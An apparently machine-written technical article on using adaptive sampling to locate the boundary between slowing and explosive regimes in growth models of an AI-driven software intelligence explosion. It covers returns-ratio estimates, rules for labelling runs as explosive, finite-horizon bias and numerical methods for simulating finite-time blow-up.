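# Adaptive sampling to find the boundary between growth regimes in economic and AI takeoff models

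## Growth models with a threshold, and why ordinary sampling wastes runs

Growth models are equations for how fast a quantity such as output, population or technology increases, given its present level. In some of the models that economists and AI researchers write, growth slows down or settles at a constant percentage rate on one side of a threshold, while on the other side it speeds up so much that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Each kind of long-run behaviour is a regime, and the parameter values at which one regime gives way to the other form the regime boundary. Adaptive sampling is a way to find that boundary with few simulation runs, using the results so far to choose where to run the model next.

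Models with a singularity predate the current interest in AI. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and dated its singularity to Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer took up the idea, finding that over the very long run population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

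The recent models concern AI that does AI research. Better software provides more or better artificial researchers, which may then improve the software even faster. If this loop accelerates on a fixed stock of computing hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest model, a single number determines whether the loop accelerates or fades out.

### The growth equation and its solutions

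The usual starting point is the idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the level of software, in the sense of how much useful work a fixed amount of computing yields, and E is research effort. Some versions carry a constant in front for the productivity of each researcher, which a suitable choice of units for E absorbs. The exponents are easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which leaves the growth rate on the left:

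(dA/dt)/A = A^(−β) E^λ

The exponent λ measures the return to effort at a given moment, so doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Economists normally expect λ to be at most 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β is above 0, growth therefore keeps slowing under constant effort and stays exponential only if effort grows exponentially. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and this quotient is the returns ratio, r. Dividing the historical growth rate of software by that of the research effort behind it gives a rough estimate of r.

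Now suppose that AI systems do all the research while the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so effort is proportional to software: E = kA, with k a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, writing c for k^λ and ε for λ − β,

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The growth exponent ε equals β(r − 1). With β positive, ε is above 0 exactly when r is above 1.

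Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a numerical example of the same contest. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and any number of them fits within 8 months. The threshold between these two regimes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

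The continuous equation has an exact solution. Let A₀ be the starting level and g = cA₀^ε the initial growth rate. Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt, and integrating from the start to time t gives

A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε) = εct

Solving for A:

A(t) = A₀ (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

When ε is negative the bracket grows with time and A follows a power of t: a straight line at ε = −1, a quadratic at ε = −1/2. Software still passes every finite level eventually, but its growth rate, g/(1 − εgt), falls towards zero. At ε = 0 the formula breaks down and the equation itself becomes dA/dt = cA, which is ordinary exponential growth. When ε is positive the bracket shrinks and reaches zero when εgt = 1. At that moment A is infinite, so the blow-up time is

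T* = 1/(εg)

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord expects the equation to stop matching reality at some point before T*, much as exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He also shows that the jump from exponential growth straight to a singularity comes from the power law, since other equations give faster-than-exponential growth that never diverges.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, whereas most other writers, and all the sections that follow, use it for λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because both versions have their threshold at 1, but distances from the threshold differ. Ord's r minus 1 is ε, which equals β times the distance in the other notation. The two distances almost coincide when β is near 1, but with β = 0.3, a model 0.05 above the threshold in Ord's notation has a ratio λ/β of about 1.17, which is 0.17 above the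 threshold. "Close to the boundary" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which r it refers to.

### The example model

The worked example from here on uses the equation above with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives ε = 0.39 and r = 1.386. Li and colleagues use these values for illustration and attribute them to the central estimates in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a working paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published in September 2026. The paper argues that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months.

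A λ of 1.40 is above the usual ceiling of 1. Read literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, call such values unrealistic and attribute them to sparse data, but they hope the data pin down the ratio r better than either exponent. The position of the boundary depends only on this ratio. The blow-up date depends on ε, and two models with the same r but different β blow up at different times.

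The remaining number is the initial growth rate. Li and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so g = ln 2/4.5 = 0.154 a month, and

T* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

Software in this model first doubles in 3.94 months rather than 4.5, because growth is already accelerating. The next two doublings take 3.0 and 2.3 months, and each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If 4.5 months is instead the length of the first actual doubling, T* moves to 19.0 months. Two people using the same exponents and the same "doubling time" can therefore report blow-up dates more than two months apart.

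The example is also close to an estimate in the Chan paper. According to Dong Jing (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn, the paper's estimate is that AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if AI research is fully automated. In the example model, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after nine tenths of T*, which is 15 months, or 17 months if the first real doubling takes 4.5 months.

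The 16.7 months is not a forecast, as Li and colleagues say. Their paper also models progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, instead of as smooth growth. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the explosion date then varies between simulations. Nine tenths of simulated histories explode between 13.4 and 21.0 months if each improvement raises software by 10%. The date is also very sensitive to r close to the threshold. With β and g as above, T* is about 129 months at r = 1.05 and more than fifty years at r = 1.01.

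### Published estimates of r

Published estimates do not establish which side of 1 the real-world ratio lies on. The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research institute's longer paper, measures output as the playing strength that each update added to the open-source engine Stockfish, converted into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measures input as the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is a little more than one standard error away.

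Epoch AI had much poorer data for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. For each, it had only an average growth rate of efficiency for output and a count of publishing authors for input, so it started from a loose prior over the parameters and updated on that one data point. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly. The model is also about the efficiency of running a system, while the computer vision figure measures the efficiency of training one and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data one needs.

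Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, which are closer to the case that matters. Counting published papers as the input gave a central estimate higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval entirely above 1. They distrust this input measure because language models benefited a lot from work in neighbouring fields. Their alternative uses OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, computing spend grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With a weight of 0.67 on computing and 0.33 on staff, r is 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

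| What the estimate covers | Central r | Uncertainty | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not significantly above 1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not significantly above 1 | Eth and Davidson |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | not significantly above 1 | Eth and Davidson |
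| OpenAI's inputs, 2022–2025 | 0.96 (calculated from their growth rates) | no interval | Ho and Whitfill |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | two separate estimates | Epoch AI |

Some of the sources in the table are not independent. Eth and Davidson take their figures from Epoch AI's work, Ho and Whitfill use the same statistical method for their paper counts, and the Chan paper, which Eth and Davidson co-wrote, builds on Ho and Whitfill. Their agreement that r is probably a bit above 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

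Researchers also disagree about the model itself, and this could matter more than the intervals. Research requires experiments, which need computing power, and in a software intelligence explosion that computing power is fixed. Ho and Whitfill model progress as a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and computing, in which extra labour helps less if computing does not grow with it. With a weight of two thirds on computing, the ratio that decides the regime is a third of λ/β. In the example model, this lowers the ratio from 1.386 to 0.46, well into the regime where growth slows. Epoch AI has a similar concern, because hardware and software have historically improved together, and it does not regard its estimates as strong evidence for a singularity from software alone. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about workarounds, such as algorithms that let experiments use less computing power.

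So the boundary runs through the middle of the range that researchers consider plausible. Anyone who simulates such a model needs to know where the boundary is.

### What evenly spread runs cost

Suppose a researcher does not know that the threshold is at r = 1 and looks for it by running the model 100 times, at values of r spread evenly from 0.727 to 2.094. That range holds most of the software estimates in the table. About 7% of the runs land within 0.05 of the threshold, because that band is 0.1 wide and the whole range is 1.367 wide. About 76 runs land above 1.05, and all of them explode. Another 17 land below 0.95, and none of them do. After the first few of each, the rest of those 93 runs add almost no information about where the boundary is.

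Even the 7 runs inside the band locate the boundary only roughly. On an even grid, the last run that fails to explode and the first that does are about 0.014 apart, and the boundary could be anywhere between them. Random draws are worse, with an average gap of about 0.027, because the boundary is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. In both cases the gap is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so each extra decimal place of precision takes ten times as many runs.

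The number of runs a grid needs grows quickly with the number of parameters. If λ and β are separate unknowns, the boundary is the line λ = β, and a grid with 100 values of each takes 10,000 runs. Adding the weight on computing from the Cobb-Douglas version makes the boundary a curved surface in three dimensions, and a grid with 100 values of each parameter then takes a million runs. The number of runs hardly matters for an equation with an exact solution, but it determines whether a study is feasible for a larger model, where one run can take minutes or hours and the boundary can't be found algebraically.

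Spreading runs evenly is wasteful only when the goal is to find the boundary. Runs far from the boundary show how soon a strongly explosive model blows up, and a researcher needs them to estimate the average of some output over the whole range. The example model is useful for testing methods that look for the boundary because its threshold is known to be r = 1.

An adaptive design starts with a few widely spaced runs, uses them to estimate where the regime changes, and makes the next run where that estimate is most uncertain. Each result shifts or narrows the region that could still contain the boundary, so most runs use parameter values whose regime the researcher cannot yet predict.

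## Deciding what counts as explosive and labelling each run

An adaptive design can use a run only once the run has a label. Writers on growth use "explosive" in several senses, and a run can be explosive in one sense but not another. The boundary a study finds therefore depends on both the model and the labelling rule. In the example model, the boundary lies at r = 1 under one common rule and at r = 1.50 under another, and it drops to r = 0.69 if automation gives research a large initial boost.

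### Rule 1: a singularity

The strictest reading is the literal one: a run is explosive if A becomes infinite at a finite date. For the example model the exact solution settles the matter. Ord gives a test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress depends only on the level reached so far. Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the blow-up time:

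T* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The model has a singularity if this integral is finite (Ord calls this the blow-up condition) and f(A) is above 0 at every level from A₀ upwards. If f reached zero at some level, growth could stop there. For the example model's power law, the integral equals the blow-up time already found, 1/(εg), when ε is positive, and is infinite otherwise.

Ord's counterexample to the power law's jump from exponential growth to a singularity is

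dA/dt = A log A

If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. A still takes infinitely long to reach infinity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Substituting u = log A gives du/dt = u, so log A grows exponentially and A(t) = A₀^(e^t), which is double exponential growth. Multiplying the right-hand side by log log A gives triple exponential growth, still without a singularity. Raising the last logarithmic factor to any power above 1, as in A(log A)², makes the integral finite, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

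Ord regards this zone between exponential and singular growth as narrow, at least for equations of this kind. The A log A form could arise if A counts researchers and weak spillovers between them make each one's contribution proportional to the logarithm of their number. Any duplication of work, or any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, could easily push the model out of the zone.

Even so, the counterexample shows how easily a program can mislabel a run. Suppose software follows dA/dt = gA log A from A₀ = e, so that it starts with the example model's growth rate of 0.154 a month. By the time the example model diverges, software in the counterexample has grown about 160,000-fold. After 43 months it exceeds 1.8 × 10^308, the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can hold. A program that treats numerical overflow as a singularity would label the run explosive, which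 is wrong under the singularity rule.

More generally, the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but a run visits only finitely many levels. Faster growth over one range can make up for slow growth over another. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. A modeller who has a formula for f can check the integral, but a large simulation with many interacting variables may have no single f to integrate, in which case the label depends on an extrapolation.

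An advantage of the singularity label is that it hardly depends on how one measures progress. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A, so researchers using either measure will assign the same label. The exceptions are measures that can diverge while others stay finite. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100%, even though the success rate itself is finite.

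### Rule 2: acceleration that keeps pace with progress

A second approach looks at the growth rate instead of the end point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed and asks how the growth rate g_A = (dA/dt)/A responds to further progress. A software intelligence explosion occurs if

lim inf d ln g_A / d ln A > 0, as A → ∞

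This means at every level of software, another 1% of progress raises the growth rate by at least some fixed fraction of a percent. In the example model, g_A is cA^ε, so the left side equals ε, or 0.39, at every level.

The limit excludes temporary acceleration. Tadepalli's model splits AI progress into efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own returns ratio. Because the tasks complement each other, the smaller ratio, r*, decides the outcome, and the limit above equals β(r* − 1). If efficiency improves quickly and capability slowly, research can speed up for a while, but the tasks only humans can do eventually hold it back and the growth rate falls. A researcher who checked only whether growth was accelerating at a given moment would label the same run explosive early on and not explosive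 later.

The boundary in Tadepalli's model also has a different shape. A run is explosive only if both ratios exceed 1, so the explosive regime is a quadrant with a sharp corner at (1, 1) on a chart with one ratio on each axis.

In that model, sustained acceleration and a singularity occur under exactly the same conditions. Sustained acceleration implies a singularity in general, because it makes dA/dt grow at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than 1. But in some other models a singularity occurs without sustained acceleration. If dA/dt = A(log A)², for example, the growth rate g_A is (log A)², so d ln g_A/d ln A is 2/log A. This shrinks to zero as A grows, yet A diverges at a finite date.

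The same equation shows that this rule depends on how progress is measured. If B is log A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B², and a 1% increase in B always raises B's growth rate by 1%. The run now counts as explosive under the sustained-acceleration rule, although only the scale used to measure software has changed.

A modeller who trusts the power law can apply this rule at any point of a run, long before anything diverges, by measuring the slope of log growth rate against log software. Rising growth rates alone are not enough for a run to count as explosive. Ord considers growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity, and the slope tends to zero.

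### Rule 3: an operational test

Someone planning for the consequences of fast AI progress may care much more about whether a decade of change arrives in a year than about whether growth becomes infinite. The research organisation Forethought uses tests of this kind. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tests for at least 3 or at least 10 years of AI progress within one year, or within four months. Years of progress are measured at the recent pace, and software is assumed to account for half of that progress. Since the model holds computing constant, three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar idea to technology as a whole, with a century of progress in a decade.

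A rule like this must specify a start date as well as a pace. In the example model, a year of software progress at the initial pace is a 6.3-fold improvement, so three years are eight doublings, or 256-fold. The model makes only 1.8 years of progress in its first 12 months, so it fails a test that requires three years of software progress in the first year, but the 12 months that begin shortly after month 3 contain eight doublings. If the window can begin at any time, every run with r above 1 eventually passes, because software becomes infinite, and the boundary returns to r = 1.

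If a run counts as explosive when it makes three years of software progress in its first 12 months, the boundary is at r = 1.50, with β = 1.01 and g = 0.154. Requiring ten years of progress instead moves the boundary only to r = 1.54, because a run that makes three years of progress in the first 12 months is already close to diverging within that year, and a slightly higher r makes it diverge.

An initial jump in speed has a much larger effect. Forethought's model begins with one because automating research adds a great deal of labour at once, and its central estimate is that software progress becomes eight times faster. If the example model starts at eight times its former pace, a run passes the three-year test whenever r is above 0.69. At that boundary, progress slows throughout the year from eight times the old pace to 1.4 times, but still totals eight doublings. Under Forethought's conversion,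 the test requires six years of software progress and the boundary is at r = 0.95. An operational label therefore describes how much progress happens within a period, not whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

### Ceilings, delays and diverted labour

Adding realistic features to the example model can move the boundary or remove it altogether, depending on the rule.

Software probably cannot improve forever. If the software level A has an upper limit, no run has a singularity, so the singularity rule gives every run the same label and the sampler has no boundary to find. Li and colleagues note that an explosion is also impossible if the rate at which improvements arrive levels off, even if A itself has no limit.

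In Forethought's model, software has a ceiling, and each doubling of software subtracts a constant amount from r, chosen so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.386, it falls below 1 after 28% of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on. How fast progress gets before that point depends on the height of the ceiling, which Forethought puts at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. With the example's exponents and a ceiling in the middle of that range, at 11 orders of magnitude, progress peaks at about 5.3 times its initial speed. For progress to peak at ten times its initial speed, the ceiling must be between 15 and 16 orders of magnitude up. If runs are labelled by peak speed, the boundary is therefore a curve in two parameters, the initial r and the height of the ceiling.

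**Deployment delay.** In the example model, a software improvement immediately increases the research workforce. In reality developers have to train, test and deploy a system before it can do research. Li and colleagues suppose that this takes a fixed time D, so that research labour depends on the software of D months ago while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the software of today:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) (kA(t−D))^λ

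Substituting B = A^β removes today's software from the right-hand side, which leaves

dB/dt = CB(t−D)^r, with C = βck^λ

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on what happened before the start, which is known and finite, so B stays finite. The same argument applies to each later interval of D months, so there is no singularity for any value of r, however short the delay.

For r above 1, growth is double exponential, with log A multiplied by r roughly every D months. With D = 3 months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes ten-thousandfold in roughly that time. Early growth is much slower than in the model without a delay, which has already diverged by 16.7 months. In a numerical solution that uses the example's values and assumes software was constant before the start, software has reached only about ten times its initial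 level by then.

In the delayed model, the threshold is still at r = 1. Software grows as a power of time below it and as a double exponential above it. Neither the singularity rule nor the sustained-acceleration rule detects this change, because there is no singularity on either side and the growth rate above the threshold rises only in proportion to log A. Finding this boundary requires a different test, such as whether the growth rate rises without limit. Li and colleagues caution that their proof relies on where the delay enters the equation. It does not cover a model with some instantaneous feedback.

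Ord makes a broader argument that includes a fixed delay as a special case. He models progress as a series of discrete turns around the feedback loop and calls the length of each turn its generation time. If generation times can't fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and each turn adds a finite amount, so A is finite at that date. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many turns take a finite total time and their improvements add up to an infinite total.

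The first requirement is the hard one to meet. If the nth turn takes 1/n months, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if that turn adds only 1/n to A. A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee a finite total, because larger improvements per turn can shrink the doubling time to zero while each turn takes as long as ever.

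Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip lithography could take decades. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the near term and suggest that training runs and experiments could become progressively faster. Both views could be right at first, because generation times can fall far enough to produce a long acceleration before they reach a floor. After that, growth continues at a high but constant exponential rate if each turn improves A by a fixed proportion. A singularity rule labels such a run "not explosive", even if the acceleration was dramatic.

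Developers could also assign part of the automated workforce to work other than capabilities research, such as safety research. Li and colleagues let the share that stays in capabilities research shrink as software improves, following (A/A₀)^(−γ). Research labour then grows as A^(1−γ) instead of A, and the growth exponent becomes λ(1 − γ) − β. The model explodes only if this exponent is positive, which requires γ to be below 1 − 1/r. Equivalently, the threshold in r rises from 1 to 1/(1 − γ), which is 1.11 for γ = 0.1.

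At the example's r of 1.386, a γ of 0.279 is just enough to turn the singularity into exponential growth. Developers would then divert 47% of AI labour once software was ten times better than at the start, and 85% once it was a thousand times better. Diverting a constant share θ doesn't move the threshold, but it multiplies the blow-up time by (1 − θ)^(−λ). Diverting half of the labour from the outset delays the example's blow-up from 16.7 to 44 months, which changes the label if the simulation ends at month 36.

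### The error from stopping at a finite horizon

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the choice of horizon shifts the boundary even in the basic model. Let H be the horizon, and suppose the researcher labels a run explosive if it diverges before H. Since T* = 1/(εg), this happens only if

ε > 1/(gH)

With g = 0.154 a month and H = 120 months, ε has to exceed 0.054. At β = 1.01, this puts the apparent threshold at r = 1.054 instead of 1. The apparent threshold rises to 1.107 with a horizon of 60 months and to 1.268 with a horizon of 24 months.

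The error always has the same sign because slow explosions are labelled "not explosive". More runs don't reduce it. The evenly spaced grid of 100 runs in the previous section located the boundary to within about 0.014. With a ten-year horizon, the same grid would locate a boundary 0.054 away from the true one, and an adaptive design would find the same wrong value with fewer runs.

To choose a horizon, first decide how large an error in r is tolerable. Call it δ. Then

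H ≥ 1/(gβδ)

For the example model, an error of 0.02 takes 321 months, or almost 27 years. Halving the error doubles the horizon.

If g or β varies between runs, a single horizon must be set from the smallest value of gβ in the study. A horizon that is too short for some runs also distorts the boundary's shape. When ε and g both vary, the apparent boundary is the curve εg = 1/H, so slow-growing models need a larger ε to count as explosive. Giving each run its own horizon of m/g, with the same m for every run, avoids this distortion because the apparent threshold is then ε = 1/m whatever the initial growth rate. The error in r is 1/(mβ), so it still depends on β. In a model with β = 0.3, the ten-year horizon above would put the apparent threshold at r = 1.18.

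The horizon also affects the estimated probability of an explosion. Li and colleagues use an illustrative prior for r that gives a 74.3% probability that r exceeds 1. Among the cases above 1, 15.0% take longer than five years to diverge and 7.4% take longer than ten. The estimated probability would therefore be about 69% with a ten-year horizon and about 63% with a five-year horizon.

Many programs stop a run and label it explosive when A passes a large number. This adds an error in the opposite direction, since ordinary exponential growth eventually passes any finite cap. In the example model with a ten-year horizon, a cap at a million times the starting level puts the apparent threshold at r = 0.96, and a cap at a trillion times puts it at r = 1.03.

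Setting the cap at A₀e^(gH), the level that exponential growth at the initial rate would reach by the horizon, removes the error in the basic model. Over 120 months this is about 107 million times the starting level. If ε is positive, growth is faster than its initial rate throughout and the run passes the cap before the horizon, whereas a run with negative ε falls short. This works only because growth under the power law accelerates or decelerates for the whole run. In Tadepalli's model, a temporary acceleration could carry a run past the cap, and the label would again be wrong under the singularity rule.

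**Censored runs.** A run that reaches its horizon H without diverging shows only that T* is later than H, so a third label, "undecided", is more accurate than "not explosive". The growth rate at the horizon often helps to resolve these cases. At r = 1.02, the example model has not diverged after 120 months, but its growth rate is 60% higher than at the start. At r = 0.98, it is 27% lower. If the researcher assumes a power law, these changes are enough to label the first run explosive and the second not explosive. Otherwise, the run at 1.02 remains undecided until a longer simulation or an argument about f resolves it.

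### Matching the rule to the question

Using a finite horizon is a mistake only if the question is about what happens eventually. If the question is whether the example model diverges within ten years, the correct boundary is r = 1.054, not r = 1. The labelling rule should therefore fit the question and be fixed before the first run, because changing it later changes the labels that guided the sampling.

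| Question | Labelling rule | Boundary in the example model | What to report with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a singularity at all? | Blow-up condition; in a simulation, divergence before a horizon of at least 1/(gβδ) | r = 1, or up to δ higher in a simulation | The tolerated error δ and the assumed form of f at levels that no run reached |
| Does the model diverge before a given date? | Divergence before that date, with the date as the horizon | r = 1.054 for 120 months | The date and the initial growth rate |
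| Does progress keep accelerating in proportion to itself? | Slope of log growth rate against log A stays above zero | r = 1 | The measure of A and the range over which the slope was positive |
| How much progress arrives within a planning period? | A stated number of years of progress within a stated window | r = 1.50 for three years of software progress in the first 12 months; 0.69 after an eightfold initial speed-up | The reference pace, the start of the window and any initial speed-up |
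| How dramatic is the acceleration in a model with a ceiling? | Peak growth rate above a stated multiple of its initial value | None at r = 1.386 alone; it depends on the ceiling, which must be 15 to 16 orders of magnitude up for a tenfold speed-up | The height of the ceiling and how r declines towards it |
| Does a model with a fixed deployment delay accelerate without limit? | Growth rate rises without limit | r = 1, between power-law and double exponential growth | The length of the delay and where it enters the equation |

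## Running the simulation up to a singularity

The example model diverges after 16.65 months. A program that advances it in equal time steps can run past that date and return a finite number, while a more accurate program may stop with an overflow error. Neither result gives the blow-up date. A change of variables avoids both problems and gives an output that varies smoothly across the regime boundary.

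### Why fixed time steps miss the singularity

Euler's method is the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. It computes the current rate of change, assumes that this rate holds for a whole time step, and repeats. With steps of h months and A₀ = 1, the example model becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + h g Aₙ^1.39

With one-month steps, the Euler run gives A = 64 at month 16, when the exact solution is about 4,100. By month 17 the exact solution has diverged, but the Euler value is 114. It reaches 1,400 at month 20 and does not overflow double precision until month 37. A study with a 36-month horizon would therefore record a finite value, about 10^243, for a run that should have ended in month 17.

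The fixed step acts like the fixed deployment delay in the previous section. Improvements made during a month do not speed up research until the month is over, so each step multiplies a finite A by a finite factor. Late in the run, each step multiplies log A by about 1.39, which is the same double exponential growth as in the delayed model. Smaller steps bring the run closer to the exact solution before T*, but A is still finite at T* for any step size.

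*On the computation of blow-up* (Stuart and Floater, 1990) shows how and why fixed steps fail for single equations. Implicit methods, which use the rate at the end of each step, fail in a different way. With one-month steps, the implicit version of Euler's method has no solution for the next step once A passes 14.6, so the program stops months before T*.

### Better variables and a better clock

A common first fix is to compute x = log A instead of A. The example model becomes dx/dt = g e^(εx), and one-month Euler steps now give A = 340 at month 16 and 1,520 at month 17. These values are closer, but the run still continues past T* and doesn't overflow until month 22. Taking logarithms lets the program represent larger values of A, but it does not remove the singularity.

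Simulating on a log scale is enough when a model grows very fast without a singularity. On a log scale, the counterexample dA/dt = gA log A could run for 384 years before overflowing, instead of 43 months. Li and colleagues simulated their model with a deployment delay on a log scale, using Euler steps of 0.001 months. Halving the step changed log A by at most 0.014% at the dates they compared. Repeating a few runs with half the step is a check that takes little compute for any model.

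For a true singularity, the time step has to shrink as growth speeds up. The simplest rule is to choose each step so that A rises by a fixed percentage. In the example model, the steps then form a geometric series, and their sum estimates the blow-up time. The estimate is 17.8 months with 10% growth per step and 16.76 months with 1%, compared with the true value of 16.65 months.

Once A passes about 10^40, the time left before T* is smaller than the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers near 16.65, so adding a step that small no longer changes the date. A standard solver may then report that its step size is too small, which is worth recording as evidence of a possible singularity.

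Error tolerances can cause a similar problem. A solver that must keep the absolute error in A below a fixed value needs more and more computation as A grows, for unnecessary precision. The algorithm in *Adaptivity and blow-up detection for nonlinear evolution problems* (2015) loosens its tolerances as it approaches the singularity to keep the relative error balanced. In the paper's three tests, the algorithm appeared to converge to the blow-up time without passing it.

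*A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs* (Hoel and Meo, 2026) derives a more efficient step-size rule from how much each step's error shifts the blow-up date. For dA/dt = f(A), one Euler step of length h has an error in A of about ½h²f′f. Since A grows at rate f, it takes a time of about ½h²f′ to make up that difference, so late errors in A shift the blow-up date only slightly. Making every step's time error equal requires h to be proportional to 1/√f′, so in the example model the steps shrink as A^(−0.195) instead of A^(−0.39).

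For a broad class of fast-growing functions f, Hoel and Meo prove that the error in the blow-up time is proportional to the chosen tolerance and the number of steps to one over the tolerance. Using fixed steps takes more of them, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of one over the tolerance. In their tests on dx/dt = x², the methods of Stuart and Floater and of Cho and Wu also needed more steps by this logarithmic factor.

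**Rescaled time.** The singularity disappears from the calculation if calendar time becomes an output. Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *New numerical methods for blow-up problems*, replace time with a new variable that goes to infinity at the blow-up date. One of their choices amounts to using log A as the clock. With x = log(A/A₀), the example model becomes

dt/dx = e^(−εx)/g

The program moves forward in equal steps of x and computes the date at which A reaches each level:

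t = T*(1 − e^(−εx))

This date approaches T* smoothly and never passes it. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the rate several times per step, needs one step per doubling of A. After 20 steps, A is about a million times its starting level and 2.3 days remain before T*. The numerical error in T* is less than two minutes.

A clock based on log A stops if A stops growing, as it can in a model with a ceiling. Arc length along the curve of log A against time is safer because it keeps advancing both when growth is slow and when it is very fast. Polyanin and Shingareva treat arc length along the curve of the original variable as a special case of their method.

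**A variable that falls in a straight line.** If the growth exponent is known and positive, the substitution u = A^(−ε) removes the difficulty completely:

du/dt = −ε A^(−ε−1) dA/dt

= −ε A^(−ε−1) · cA^(1+ε) = −εc

So u falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T*. Euler's method is exact for a straight line, whatever the step size. A wrong exponent turns the line into a curve that still reaches zero at T*. For example, 1/A flattens out on the way to zero, which makes the date hard to read off.

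For a larger model, ε is rarely known, so the reciprocal of the growth rate is more practical because it needs no exponent. In the example model, 1/g_A is 6.49 months at the start and falls by 0.39 months every month, so it also reaches zero at T*. Its slope is −ε, so you can read both the exponent and the blow-up date from a plot of 1/g_A against time. The line rises if ε is negative and is flat at the threshold, where ε = 0.

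### Estimating the blow-up time from a run that stopped

A simulation can't reach infinite A, so the program should stop at a preset level of A and estimate the time left until the singularity. For a power law, that time is 1/(εg_A), where g_A is the growth rate of A when the run stops. In the example model, a run that stops when A reaches a million times its starting level ends at 16.57 months, 0.08 months before the singularity.

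Close to the threshold, the remainder is much larger. At r = 1.05, a run that reaches a million times its starting level is only about halfway through its 129 months, so reporting the stopping date as T* would underestimate it by 64 months. To come within 0.01 months of T* without estimating the remainder, the run would have to continue to a level of about 10^81.

The dates at which A passes successive milestones also determine T*. The example model first doubles at 3.943 months, doubles again at 6.952 and a third time at 9.248. The last two gaps are 3.009 and 2.296 months. If each gap keeps shrinking in the same proportion, the rest of them add up to

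2.296²/(3.009 − 2.296) ≈ 7.40 months

which gives 16.65 months for T*, from a run that has grown only eightfold. Hirota and Ozawa (2004), in *A Method of Estimating the Blow-up Time and Blow-up Rate*, build such a converging sequence of dates after transforming the equations. Their *Numerical method of estimating the blow-up time and rate* (2006) uses arc length for the transformation and the formula above, known as Aitken's Δ² method, to speed up the convergence.

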